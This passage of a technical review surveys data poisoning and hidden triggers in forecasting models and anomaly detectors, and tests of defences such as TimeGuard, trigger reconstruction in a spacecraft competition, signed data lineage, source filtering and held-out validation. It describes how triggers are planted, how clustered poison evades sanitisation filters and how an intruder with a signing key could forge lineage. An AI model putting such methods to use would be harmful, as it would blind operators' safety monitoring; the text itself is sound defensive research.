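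On the first three datasets, both detectors partly separated BackTime's series from clean data, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.80. AUCs for BadTime's inputs were close to 0.5, except for GDN on ETTm2, which reached 0.63.

Even the higher figures would not have helped an operator much. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GDN caught 5.8% of BackTime's alterations on ETTh2, where its AUC was 0.80. The best detection rate on any dataset was 12.7% for BackTime and 8% for BadTime, so at least 87% of the altered data would have passed in each case.

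The comparison between the attacks is uneven. The detectors were run on BackTime's poisoned series, which contain both the attacker's trigger and the target pattern. For BadTime, they were run only on live inputs with the trigger added, on the reasoning that the victim never sees the altered training data. The low scores therefore don't show how easily someone with access to BadTime's poisoned training windows could detect the poisoning.

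To check the detectors, Xiang and colleagues also shifted readings by three standard deviations at the trigger's positions. GDN separated the shifted readings from the rest almost perfectly on three of the six datasets. On the weather data, USAD caught only about a fifth of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, so its failure to find a subtler trigger there is weak evidence that the trigger is hard to detect.

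Liu and colleagues trained USAD on the clean test data and ran it on the poisoned training data from three traffic datasets. Its AUC was 0.49 to 0.53 for TDBA and 0.53 to 0.57 for BackTime. They ran no comparable test with an obvious alteration, so USAD may simply be a poor detector for this traffic data. They also counted only the timestamps with triggers as anomalies, so if USAD flagged the target pattern that follows a trigger, they would have counted a useful alarm as a false one.

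In both studies, the researchers who designed the attack also chose the detectors and trained them on clean data. An operator who suspects the whole archive may have no clean data to train on. GDN is itself a forecasting detector, but it was trained on clean data, so these tests don't show how it would behave with a trigger planted in it.

A score near 0.5 from one detector also doesn't mean that the altered and genuine data are statistically indistinguishable, in which case no test on the values could work. Nguyen and colleagues found a difference in BackTime's series by measuring how closely each training window resembles its nearest neighbours, whereas USAD and GDN look for readings that depart from normal. On the weather data, the planted windows were conspicuously similar to one another in the altered variables.

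### Training on the windows that look reliable

Nguyen and colleagues use this similarity in TimeGuard, a training method that needs no clean data. It chooses which windows to learn from separately for each variable. If an attack alters 30% of the variables, the other 70% in a poisoned window are still genuine, and discarding the whole window would waste them.

TimeGuard starts with a small set of windows that pass two filters, each of which keeps 20% of the windows. One filter keeps windows that differ from their nearest neighbours. The other uses a second model, trained to reconstruct the past from the future, and keeps windows whose past it reconstructs well, because a planted trigger creates a link from past to future but no consistent link in the other direction.

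After ten rounds of training on this set, the method adds more windows over another 90 rounds. It chooses windows that differ from their neighbours and that the forecaster already predicts well. The set never exceeds half of the data.

The neighbour filter is based on a proof about a simplified forecaster that averages the outcomes of past windows and gives similar windows more weight. For a triggered input x, the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target is at most

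N_g M ε / (N_p e^(−γσ²)) + Lσ.

Here N_g and N_p are the numbers of genuine and planted windows, σ is the root-mean-square distance from x to the planted windows, and ε is the largest weight of any genuine window. M is the largest gap between a genuine outcome and the target, γ sets how fast the weights fall with distance, and L is an upper bound on how fast the target changes with the input.

The upper bound on the attacker's error gets smaller as the planted windows move closer to x. A tight cluster therefore makes the attack accurate, as long as no genuine window is also close to x. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that successful attacks tend to produce such clusters. The proof doesn't establish this, because an upper bound on the error doesn't rule out an accurate attack with scattered windows. An attacker who knew about TimeGuard would have reason to look for such an attack.

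The main tests used three attacks: a fixed random trigger, a trigger adapted from an attack on time-series classifiers, and BackTime. The table gives the BackTime results. A larger distance from the attacker's pattern means less of the attack remains.

| Dataset | Distance from pattern, undefended | Distance from pattern, TimeGuard | Clean error, undefended | Clean error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
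| PEMS03 | 14.2 | 39.3 | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| Weather | 15.9 | 66.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| ETTm1 | 0.81 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.27 |

BackTime was the hardest of the three to remove. On PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the distance from 17.8 to 104.7 for the random trigger and from 14.7 to 57.8 for the adapted one. Clean error there rose by at most 2.5%, within the 5% that Nguyen and colleagues claim. But on ETTm1, clean error rose by about 14% under BackTime and 8% under the random trigger. TimeGuard also made training take 58% longer on average.

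These figures from Nguyen and colleagues measure how far the forecast is from the attacker's pattern, not how often the attack succeeds. The main results don't include that distance for a model trained on clean data, so it's unclear how much of the backdoor is left on ETTm1, where triggered forecasts were still almost as close to the attacker's pattern as ordinary forecasts were to the real data.

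The 13 older defences in the comparison did worse overall. Filters that evaluate whole windows had little effect, probably because the genuine variables hid the altered ones. Methods that look for unusual training losses failed because the models learned the planted windows about as quickly as the genuine ones. The best older method raised the distance on PEMS03 from 14.2 to 22.4 under BackTime, but it increased the clean error by 7.7% and needed verified clean data. When Nguyen and colleagues made TimeGuard evaluate whole windows too, the distance reached only 14.9.

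Nobody in these tests used TimeGuard to train an anomaly detector, where its preference for unusual windows could backfire. An unlabelled attack in the archive may look different from everything around it, so the neighbour filter would tend to keep it. Bopeto, the cleaning method for contaminated archives, instead deletes records that the network learns in an unusual way. An operator worried about both hidden triggers and unlabelled attacks can't assume that one filter handles both.

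### Removing a trigger after training

An operator who receives a finished model can't control how someone else trained it. Xiang and colleagues tried to remove BadTime by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on clean data. They scored removal from 0%, when the trigger worked as before, to 100%, when the forecast was as far from the attacker's pattern as a clean model's.

Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data removed 52% of the trigger's effect on ETTh1, 18% on ETTm1 and 20% on the weather data. Fine-tuning on half of the data removed 86% to 95%, but this repeats much of the training that the operator paid someone else to do. Deleting the 90% of channels in the model's last block that were least active on clean data removed only 12% to 34% of the effect.

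In every case, the clean error stayed within 0.05 of a clean model's, so it gave no indication of whether the trigger was gone.

Checking live inputs for triggers was no more successful. Nguyen and colleagues adapted three such checks from other fields, and the best had an average AUC of 0.55. Another increased the time to process 200 inputs from about two seconds to more than 200 seconds.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

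Participants in the European Space Agency's competition received poisoned models and had to work out the triggers. The task simulates that of an auditor who has to check an updated model without seeing the data used for the update, for example because a subcontractor trained the model. The competition ran from May to August 2025 on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

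The data were 14 years of real telemetry from one mission, in three channels averaged over ten-minute intervals. The organisers trained a clean model to forecast the next 400 steps, almost three days, from the previous 400. They then made 45 poisoned copies by fine-tuning the clean model on recent data, with a different trigger added at regular intervals for each copy. Each trigger lasted 75 steps, or 12.5 hours, and could affect one or more channels. When its input contained the trigger, a poisoned model repeated the trigger in its forecast.

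The poisoned stretch was a thirtieth of the full record, but it made up half of the data used for fine-tuning. If operators update a model on recent telemetry, it can therefore learn a trigger from a small part of the archive. The organisers dropped triggers that the model failed to learn well enough, so the 45 models don't show how often such an attack succeeds.

Participants received the clean data, the clean model and the length of the triggers. They knew that the poisoned models copied the triggers, but not what shapes the triggers had or how long the models took to respond. The score was the average error across a trigger's 225 values, as a fraction of the trigger's range, with each error capped at 1. The final ranking used 30 of the 45 triggers.

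| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' method | 0.150 |
| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

Of the 217 teams, half did better than a blank answer and 34% beat the organisers' method, many of them by reusing a solution that one participant had made public. The winner's error was about a quarter of the blank answer's, so an auditor can recover a good approximation of a trigger under these conditions.

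The winning method inserted 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, into clean telemetry and looked for those that the model reproduced. It refined the best candidate with small changes and then used the copying behaviour directly. If f is the poisoned model, X a clean input and δ a candidate trigger, the candidate changes the forecast by

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X).

For the true trigger, this change is approximately the trigger itself, so the method repeatedly replaced δ with G(δ). This brings δ closer to the true trigger if the starting guess is good enough.

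This last step wouldn't work against BackTime or BadTime, whose triggers look different from the patterns they produce. An auditor would have to search for an unknown trigger and an unknown response together, usually without knowing the trigger's length. The winner also assumed that the triggers had simple shapes because people had designed them, but BackTime's triggers come from an optimisation procedure.

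The competition also did not test whether an auditor can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. Participants knew that the models were poisoned, and only one of the 45 triggers was blank, so the results give no useful false-alarm rate. That rate matters in practice because a model can also learn an unfamiliar response from harmless data. Kotowski and colleagues give new command sequences and spacecraft manoeuvres as examples. They want auditors to reconstruct the whole pattern so that engineers who know the spacecraft can judge whether it is an attack.

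## Tests of data lineage as a defence

Contestants in the Trojan Horse Hunt had to work out what a model had learned without seeing its training data. Lineage records put an operator in a better position because they list which data went into each model and where those data came from. The operator can use them to check that nobody has altered the data since collection, to test all the data from one source together, and to limit or repair the damage when some data turn out to be bad. Few experiments have tested these uses so far, and most used classifiers, not anomaly detectors.

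### What the records contain

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a fairly complete design called VAMP, which adapts an earlier system for authenticating photos and video. Every dataset gets a manifest, a small file that identifies the dataset, points to its sources and holds a cryptographic hash of its contents. For telemetry, an operator would want to record the firmware version, time zone and export script version as well as the sensor, time and unit.

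VAMP uses standard hashes such as SHA2-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. VAMP can also hash a large file in chunks, which helps to locate a change. For example, a sensor that reports once a second produces 86,400 readings a day, and 24 hourly hashes, totalling 768 bytes, would show which hour someone had edited.

The dataset's creator then signs the manifest with a private key. Before training, the model's builder uses the matching public key to check that the manifest comes from that creator, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. VAMP checks the training software the same way, so a tampered script also fails.

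When a script merges 30 daily files into a training set, the new set's manifest points to the manifests of all 30 files. The finished model's manifest points to its training data and software. These pointers form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. An engineer can follow it from a model to the original recordings, or from a recording to the models trained on it.

A signature alone doesn't prove when somebody signed, because an attacker may have set the signing computer's clock. Stokes and colleagues therefore also enter each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that preserves the order of entries. A simple append-only log can do something similar if every entry includes the hash of the one before. Rewriting an entry then changes all the later hashes, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change.

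Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but do not report testing it against an attack. They write about preventing poisoning, but the hashes reveal only changes made after the data were signed. If an export script wrongly converts Celsius to Fahrenheit before the operator computes the first hash, the wrong values pass every later hash check, so computing the first hash earlier protects more of the pipeline.

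### From a bad model back to a bad batch

Suppose a retrained detector starts to miss a fault that its predecessor caught. An engineer uses the new model's manifest to find its training batches and compares them with the old model's. Perhaps the only difference is a new version of the export script, which wrote some readings in Fahrenheit. The engineer can then follow the lineage graph from that script to every other dataset and model it affected, correct or remove the bad batches, and retrain. This works only if the operator has kept the old data, code and settings as well as their hashes.

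Slow poisoning makes the repair harder, because each detector screens the training data for the next. In the invented sensor example from the earlier sections, the attacker's readings were always at the current alarm limit, which was 106 in the first round, 107.3 in the second and 107.9 in the third. If the engineer deletes only the first batch, the later ones still contain readings that the original detector would have rejected. The engineer has to return to the last good detector and rescreen every later batch in order. That would remove the readings above 106, but not the first ones at exactly 106.

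In the Fahrenheit case, the engineer had an obvious source to suspect. Often, though, the lineage graph leads to dozens of sensors and hundreds of batches, all with valid signatures, and the engineer still has to find out which of them caused the damage.

### Models with and without each source

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method that looks for poisoned data by source. The method divides the untrusted training data into groups that share a feature of their origin, such as the device, firmware version or user account. For each group, it trains one model with the group and one without it, and compares the two on trusted data. If the model does better without the group, the method removes the whole group.

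Testing training records grouped by source device extends an older defence called RONI (reject on negative impact), which tests records one at a time. A single poisoned record usually changes a model too little to measure. A group from a bad device contains all of that device's poison, so its effect is easier to see. The method also needs only one comparison per group.

The first tests used an artificial dataset with two classes and two features. The attack mislabelled genuine records and moved their values towards the other class. Bad devices sent only poisoned records and good devices sent only genuine ones, so the groups were as clear-cut as possible. The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the classes. The table gives selected results as the final model's accuracy, in percent, on separate clean data.

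| Records per device | Bad devices | Clean data only | No defence | Filtering by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3 | 68.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 90.5 | 50.1 | 75.4 | 50.6 |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 20% | 93.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| 70 | 20% | 93.0 | 67.6 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| 70 | 70% | 92.6 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 50.0 |

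Among these settings, filtering by source helped most with 10 records per device and 20% of devices bad, where it gained about 25 points. It gained almost nothing with 70 records per device and 10% of devices bad, and with 50 records and 10% bad it did worse than no defence. It always stayed about five points or more below a model trained only on clean data. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly removing a good group has a very large negative effect. The rule is prone to this error because it removes a group whenever doing so improves the score, however slightly, and removing a good group will sometimes improve the score by chance.

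Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2018) added a calibration step to their filter in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. The step measures how much accuracy changes when a group's worth of trusted data is left out, and repeats this 20 times. The filter removes a device only if leaving out its data improves accuracy by more than the average change in those trials plus one standard deviation.

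One test used ten devices, with 100 records from each, and 300 trusted records. The new version still improved the classifier when seven devices were bad, whereas the 2017 version stopped helping at five. A second test mixed 1,000 genuine records with 200 poisoned ones. The filter needed at least 100 trusted records to do better than no defence, and about 380 to come close to the accuracy of a clean model.

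Both papers also report a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which the classifier had to tell fours from zeros. The attack used an optimisation procedure to design the poisoned images, which made up 20 of the 120 training images. The filter helped considerably with 90 trusted images and did almost as well as perfect filtering with 150. But 150 is more than the entire training set, so an operator with that many trusted images might do just as well to train on them directly, which neither paper tests.

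### One bad sensor among 50

The advantage of grouping is easiest to see in a fleet of similar machines. Suppose a utility trains one detector on readings from 50 identical pumps, each with a sensor like the invented one that supplies 1,000 records. A bad sensor supplies 2% of all records but 100% of its own group. If each test requires retraining the detector, which takes ten minutes, testing all 50,000 records one by one would take almost a year, while testing the 50 groups would take a little over eight hours.

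If every reading from the bad sensor equals 106, the old alarm limit, the limit computed from all 50 sensors rises to about 106.6. The detector then misses about 42% of readings from a fault that raises the average to 107, compared with 31% when the limit is computed without the bad sensor's group. A few hundred trusted fault readings would usually be enough to show this difference. Removing only one bad record would lower the limit by less than a thousandth of a unit.

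With many more sensors, even a whole group may have too little effect to measure. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest training models on only 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the group being tested, and averaging the results over several draws. With ten other groups, the bad sensor supplies an eleventh of the data instead of a fiftieth, and its readings push the limit to about 108.3 and the miss rate to 74%.

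The threshold of one standard deviation is low for a fleet this size. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of good groups exceed it by chance, so the filter would remove roughly eight of the 49 good sensors along with the bad one. A higher threshold would keep those sensors but let more weak poison through, and 20 calibration trials are too few to set it precisely.

A more serious problem is that an anomaly detector's trusted data may contain only healthy readings. The poisoned detector scores better than the clean one on such data, as in the single-sensor example, so the filter would keep the bad sensor. Baracaldo and colleagues avoided this problem because their classifiers had labelled examples of both classes. The section on tests of held-out validation discusses how an operator can build a trusted set that includes faults.

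Grouping by sensor also doesn't suit a plant where each record holds one value from every sensor. Leaving out a sensor there removes a column rather than rows, so the detector can no longer monitor that sensor's tank. The operator could instead group the records by week, operating shift or firmware version, but if an intruder controlled one sensor all year, every group would contain false values.

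### Filtering without trusted data

Both papers describe a variant for operators who can't confirm that any of their data is clean. It randomly splits each source's records into a training part and an evaluation part, then judges each source using the data from all the others. The evaluation must exclude the source's own records, because poisoned records could make their own source look trustworthy.

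A small simulation in the 2017 paper shows why. The true boundary between two classes was at 0, but poisoned records from one source had moved the fitted boundary to 2.84. Removing these records from the training data brought the boundary back to −0.20, but accuracy on the evaluation set fell from 82% to 78% because that set still contained mislabelled records from the same source. When the researchers removed those records from the evaluation set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the method correctly identified the source as bad.

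In 2018, Baracaldo and colleagues tested this variant on the handwritten digits. It improved the classifier when less than 25% of the data was poisoned, but not at 25%, so with 12 devices it could cope with two bad ones but not three.

Two poisoned sources can also keep each other from being detected. In another simulation, device A sent records that moved the boundary to 4.54, and device B sent mislabelled records that fell between the true boundary and the false one. Removing A's records moved the boundary back past B's, which then counted as errors. Accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, so A's data looked clean. B's records can also make a clean device's data look poisoned.

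B itself still fails the test, so Baracaldo and colleagues recommend checking every source again whenever the method flags one. Finding three bad sensors one after another in the pump fleet would then take 194 comparisons (50 + 49 + 48 + 47). That number is manageable, but rechecking works only if at least one of the colluding sources can be detected on its own.

### Guarantees based on time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, derive guarantees from the assumption that an attack lasted a limited time. An operator may be able to make this assumption without knowing which source is bad or how many records an attacker can plant. The paper's defence needs only one item of lineage, the date when each record became available.

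They describe an attack by its earliness, the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection, and its duration, the time from the first poisoned record to the last. The attacker may add or delete any number of records during the attack but can't give records dates outside that period.

The defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model for each period, such as a month, and takes a vote among the latest k models. If each model is trained on one month of data, an attack lasting τ months can corrupt at most τ models. If each is trained on the latest n months, this limit rises to τ + n − 1, because consecutive models share data.

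Suppose 20 of 24 monthly detectors raise an alarm on a new reading. An attacker who poisoned seven months of data can change at most seven votes, which leaves 13 for an alarm and 11 against. Poisoning eight months could tie the vote. If each detector had learned from three months of data, the alarm would be safe only against attacks of up to five months.

For attacks that are still going on, the guarantee counts the votes of the models that finished training before the attack could have begun. If A of these raise an alarm and B don't, then no attack that started within the last τ months can cancel the alarm as long as

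A > B + τ, for τ up to k.

With 24 detectors and τ = 8, a vote of 13 to 3 among the 16 oldest is enough.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between February 2012 and December 2017, into 41 categories. A model trained on the latest month got 54.1% right. Using 24 monthly models lowered accuracy only slightly, and a sizable share of the answers came with a guarantee against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi derived these guarantees from the votes of models trained on clean data and did not poison any headlines.

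Old data can also make a model less accurate when the world changes. On world news headlines, a model trained on the latest month was 59.0% accurate, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest twelve months. On travel headlines, using twelve months instead of one raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. A panel of detectors in a plant would face the same trade-off. The older detectors resist a recent attack because they haven't seen recent data, but for the same reason they raise false alarms after genuine drift.

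The proof should extend to detectors that output only "alarm" or "no alarm", since it requires only that each model depend solely on data from its own period. The usual screening step breaks this condition. If April's detector is used to select which of May's readings enter the training set, poisoned data from April can change May's detector even when every May reading is genuine. To meet the condition, the operator would have to screen with a fixed rule and set each detector's alarm threshold without using data from other periods.

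A defence that assumes poisoning lasts only a limited time also works poorly against slow poisoning, because the attacker relies mainly on patience. Someone who falsifies a sensor for two years can corrupt all 24 monthly models. If the models are trained weekly instead, corrupting all 24 could take less than six months.

The date also has to be the time of arrival. An intruder in the historian can rewrite readings from two years ago in an afternoon, and they will all keep their old timestamps. Hashes taken on arrival would expose the edit, so the guarantee also depends on the hashes in the lineage record.

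### An audit by AI research agents

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports a recent experiment on provenance that involved no sensors or anomaly detector. It studied AI agents that search public repositories for datasets and write up research findings from them. The researchers altered existing datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made the altered copies available to the agents alongside genuine data.

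They then gave the agents a five-part procedure for auditing a dataset before using it: look for credible papers that cite the dataset, check its downloads and similar signs of use, look for statistical anomalies, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone might have manipulated it. Each condition had 150 runs, split equally among agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Share of runs | No defence | Instructions to be a critical scientist | The same instructions plus the audit |
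|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Agent flagged the poisoning, fully or in part | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Poison affected the findings, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |

The fall in use, which the paper describes as "approximately a 46% drop", is 46 percentage points, or about 53% in relative terms. No run with the audit ended in a poisoned conclusion without any caveat or detection. In three cases, the audit also advised against using a genuine dataset because the data contained real statistical anomalies.

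This is encouraging evidence for checking data before use, but weak evidence for lineage in the engineering sense, because none of the five checks verifies a signature, a hash or a chain of processing steps. The comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. Those ratings were the agents' own summaries of the five checks, so the ranking shows which checks the agents weighted most, which may not be the ones that catch the most poison. Still, plants already use the same kind of independent comparison when they install a second level gauge.

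### False readings with valid signatures

Data can be poisoned even when its lineage records are accurate. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a regulator that trains a model on factory emissions to learn how each chemical affects air quality. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical next to the sensor on days when the air is expected to be good, so that the model doesn't connect the chemical with pollution. The sensor could sign its readings using a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences work like a fingerprint. The signatures would all be valid, because the sensor did measure those values.

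The falsified tank sensor in the slow-poisoning experiments poses the same problem. Its signature still identifies the source correctly, so a defender can group its data by source. Comparing detectors trained with and without that data could then reveal the harm, if the trusted data include the kind of fault the attacker wants to hide.

Grouping fails when the attacker controls most of the groups or the operator has grouped by the wrong feature. A malicious firmware update could alter all 50 pump sensors at once. Removing any one sensor's data would change almost nothing, because the detector would still learn the same false pattern from the other 49. If half of the sensors still run the old firmware, grouping by version would expose the problem. If all of them have the update, the operator has no clean group for comparison and has to use data from before the update.

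An intruder can also target the lineage store. Stokes and colleagues assume that the manifest database, the ledger, the certificate authorities and the operating systems of all the computers involved are secure. An intruder who has the signing key and can write to both the historian and the manifest store can replace the readings, compute new hashes and sign them, so that everything matches. A copy of the ledger outside the intruder's reach would reveal the substitution, but it holds only hashes, so the operator needs a separate backup to recover the original readings. The outside copy doesn't help if the intruder had the key before the readings were first entered.

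These attacks take skill and access. Accidents such as a faulty script or a mistaken time zone involve no forgery, so lineage is probably more dependable against them than against a capable intruder, at least where the record includes the detail that went wrong.

### The missing test on anomaly detectors

A search of research preprints found no direct test of lineage as a defence for time-series anomaly detectors, though one may exist elsewhere or under another name. Ozbek and colleagues note that many operators build their detectors offline from curated logs and exported files, where lineage should be easiest to apply. Their benchmark measured the damage from contaminated archives but did not test whether lineage records would have prevented it.

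Tests of data lineage are harder to search for because "provenance" often means something else in computer security. *Kairos* (2023) presents an intrusion detector that learns from provenance graphs, which show how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. These graphs are the telemetry the detector learns from, and they can be poisoned like any other training data.

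*Kairos* reports a poisoning test modelled on one for an earlier detector called ShadeWatcher. The researchers included a day of attack data in the training set and found that their detector still caught an attack on another day. They call this kind of test misleading because the activities on the two days differ. A detector can learn one attack as normal and still catch a different one.

The most closely related work is probably *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008), which presents a method for cleaning the training data of network anomaly detectors. The method trains many small models, each on a small slice of the data, and uses their votes to identify training records that may be attacks. As in temporal aggregation, an attack confined to a few slices can corrupt only a few votes. Cretu and colleagues report that the method significantly improved the quality of unlabelled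 training data.

An attacker who poisons one site for long enough could still reach most slices of its training data. One proposed defence is to combine models from different networks, so that the vote includes detectors trained on data the attacker never touched.

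## Tests of held-out validation as a defence

A falsified sensor can send readings with valid signatures, so an operator also has to test how a retrained detector behaves. Experiments with spam filters, image classifiers, forecasting models and network intrusion detectors give some idea of when held-out data reveal poisoning. No one appears to have directly tested a frozen validation set against slow poisoning of an industrial detector.

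### How a release check works

The operator assembles the frozen validation set from data of verified origin, labels any attacks or faults in it, and stores its hash so that later changes can be detected. Only the scoring program should have access to the set. If the training script can read it, validation data may accidentally end up in the training data. An intruder who can read the set can look for attacks that it doesn't cover.

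After each refit, the scoring program runs the new detector on the frozen set and compares its misses and false alarms with limits fixed in advance. If the new detector fails, the current one stays in service. If the operator discovers the damage only after release, they roll back to the last good version. In both cases, engineers should set aside the new training data until they know the cause, or the next refit will include the same records.

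The check has to use the alarm threshold that the detector will use in service. Ozbek and colleagues set a new threshold using clean, labelled data. If a plant computes its threshold from training data, a release check that followed their method would hide part of the damage. For the invented sensor, the check would move the poisoned limit of 107.3 back to about 106 and show no loss, while the detector in service kept the higher limit.

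The frozen set should also come from a different pipeline than the training archive. Ozbek and colleagues call their assumption of clean validation data optimistic, because a compromised data historian or a curation error can affect every part of a dataset. A script that confuses time zones will mark the same half-hour of attack as normal in both sets.

### What four kinds of validation set can reveal

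The table shows four possible validation sets applied to the invented sensor after one round of poisoning raised its alarm limit from 106 to 107.3.

| Validation set | Measure | Clean detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readings only | False alarms | 0.135% | 0.012% |
| Normal readings plus labelled faults averaging 107 | Missed fault readings | 31% | 57% |
| Normal readings plus simulated faults averaging 115 | Missed fault readings | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
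| Recent live readings, 5% of them planted at 107.3 | False alarms | 5.1% | 0.01% |

Validation on normal data alone can detect changes that make a detector too sensitive, such as those caused by a stuck sensor, but it can't show whether the detector misses attacks. The slow poisoning attack that Kravchik and colleagues describe is designed to pass this kind of check.

Labelled attacks in a held-out set reveal lost detection for the kinds of attack the set contains. They would clearly show the losses on SWaT, where the three neighbour-based detectors missed more than about 70% of attack records in at least one setting with contaminated training data, compared with 14% to 23% after clean training. The check also needs a limit on false alarms, since a detector that raises an alarm on every record misses no attacks.

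Few plants have recorded many attacks, but engineers can simulate them by adding offsets, slow drifts and stuck values to normal recordings of any sensor. The simulated faults have to be small enough to test the alarm limit, but those in the table are so large that both detectors catch nearly all of them. A range of sizes would show the smallest fault each detector can find. Simulations on recorded data also leave out the plant's reaction to a false reading, so these faults may be easier or harder to detect than a real attack.

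A rolling sample from the live stream reflects current conditions, but it can also contain poisoned readings. In the last row of the table, the attacker has started a second round and planted readings at the new limit. The clean detector raises an alarm on all of them and the poisoned detector on none, so the poisoned detector would score better on the check.

None of the four sets is likely to reveal a hidden trigger, because the trigger would have to be in the set.

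### Testing one training record at a time

In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, proposed Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) for spam filters that users retrain on incoming mail. Filtering by source extends this older defence.

To test a candidate message, the defence drew 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the filter's initial training pool. It trained one filter with the candidate and one without it, and counted how many more mistakes the first made on the validation messages. It averaged this count over five draws and rejected the candidate if the average was high enough.

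One test of held-out validation measured how training a spam filter on a message changed its classification of legitimate mail. The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and 15 repetitions of each of seven attacks that used messages full of common words. Training on the attack messages as spam makes the filter block legitimate mail that contains the same words. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam.

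The harm was easy to measure because each candidate message was one of only 21 training messages, and one version of the attack put a 98,568-word dictionary into each attack message.

RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that bid. Training on this spam does little harm to other mail, so the validation score barely changes. *IMPACT*, which also evaluates training records by their effect on held-out data, has the same weakness.

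### Poison that passes data filters

Many defences delete unusual records before training instead of using a held-out test. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks designed to get past five such filters. The filters removed records that were far from the average of their class, far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, outside the main directions of the data, or poorly fitted by a model.

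The attacks place the poisoned records in a few tight clusters, so that each has close neighbours. They then optimise the positions to do the most damage while staying within the limits of the other filters. For a linear model with two classes, all the poisoned records can sit at two points without losing effectiveness.

Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. It had almost no effect on a classifier that distinguished two handwritten digits. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm than the attacker expected, a filter based on model fit stopped much of the damage.

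A held-out test before release would have caught these attacks easily, because they caused errors on ordinary test messages. The filters examined each record separately and missed the records' combined effect, which a held-out test measures. But two of the three attacks can also target a few chosen cases, and results on a general test set might then not change.

Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted set can defeat such attacks without making the defender reject good data that look different from it. They also warn that defences relying on a trusted set are particularly vulnerable if an attacker corrupts it.

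### How clean a trusted set has to be

In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five published defences for image classifiers by adding a few poisoned or mislabelled images to the trusted set that each defence relies on.

| Defence and its purpose | Trusted images | Measure | All clean | With bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% with 1 |
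| MNTD, finds models with hidden triggers | 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 with 10 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes triggers | 1,000 | Trigger still works | 18.8% | 62.7% with 30 |
| I-BAU, removes triggers | 1,000 | Trigger still works | 12.6% | 81.8% with 8 |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% with 20 |

One bad image in 100 made the first defence much worse than random guessing, which would catch half of the poisoned images. The clean set's purity matters more than its size, since Zeng and colleagues cite defences that work with one containing less than 1% of the training data.

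People choosing clean data by hand found most images with wrong labels, but did about as well as chance when the attacker had made only small changes to the images. Meta-Sift, an automatic alternative, splits the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. This relies on poisoned images following a different distribution from clean ones. Meta-Sift selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. Winter and summer telemetry also follow different distributions, so on plant data the method might separate the seasons instead of separating poisoned data from clean data.

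A frozen set of telemetry can be just as sensitive to contamination. Suppose a week of supposedly normal readings, taken once a second, contains an unlabelled 30-minute attack. If a good detector flags the whole attack, that counts as 1,800 extra false alarms, or 0.3% of the week's readings. This would more than triple the invented sensor's usual false-alarm rate of 0.135%. A detector poisoned to accept the attack avoids these false alarms, so it scores better.

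### Trusted data in time series and network traffic

Four of the 13 older defences that Nguyen and colleagues tested on forecasting models used a verified clean subset. Three of these repair a finished model, and the fourth, PDB, intervenes during training. On the PEMS03 traffic data, the three repair methods increased the distance between the forecasts and BackTime's pattern only slightly, from 14.2 to between 18.2 and 19.7. They did better against a fixed random trigger, raising the distance from 17.8 to between 26.8 and 31.6, while PDB raised it to 54.7.

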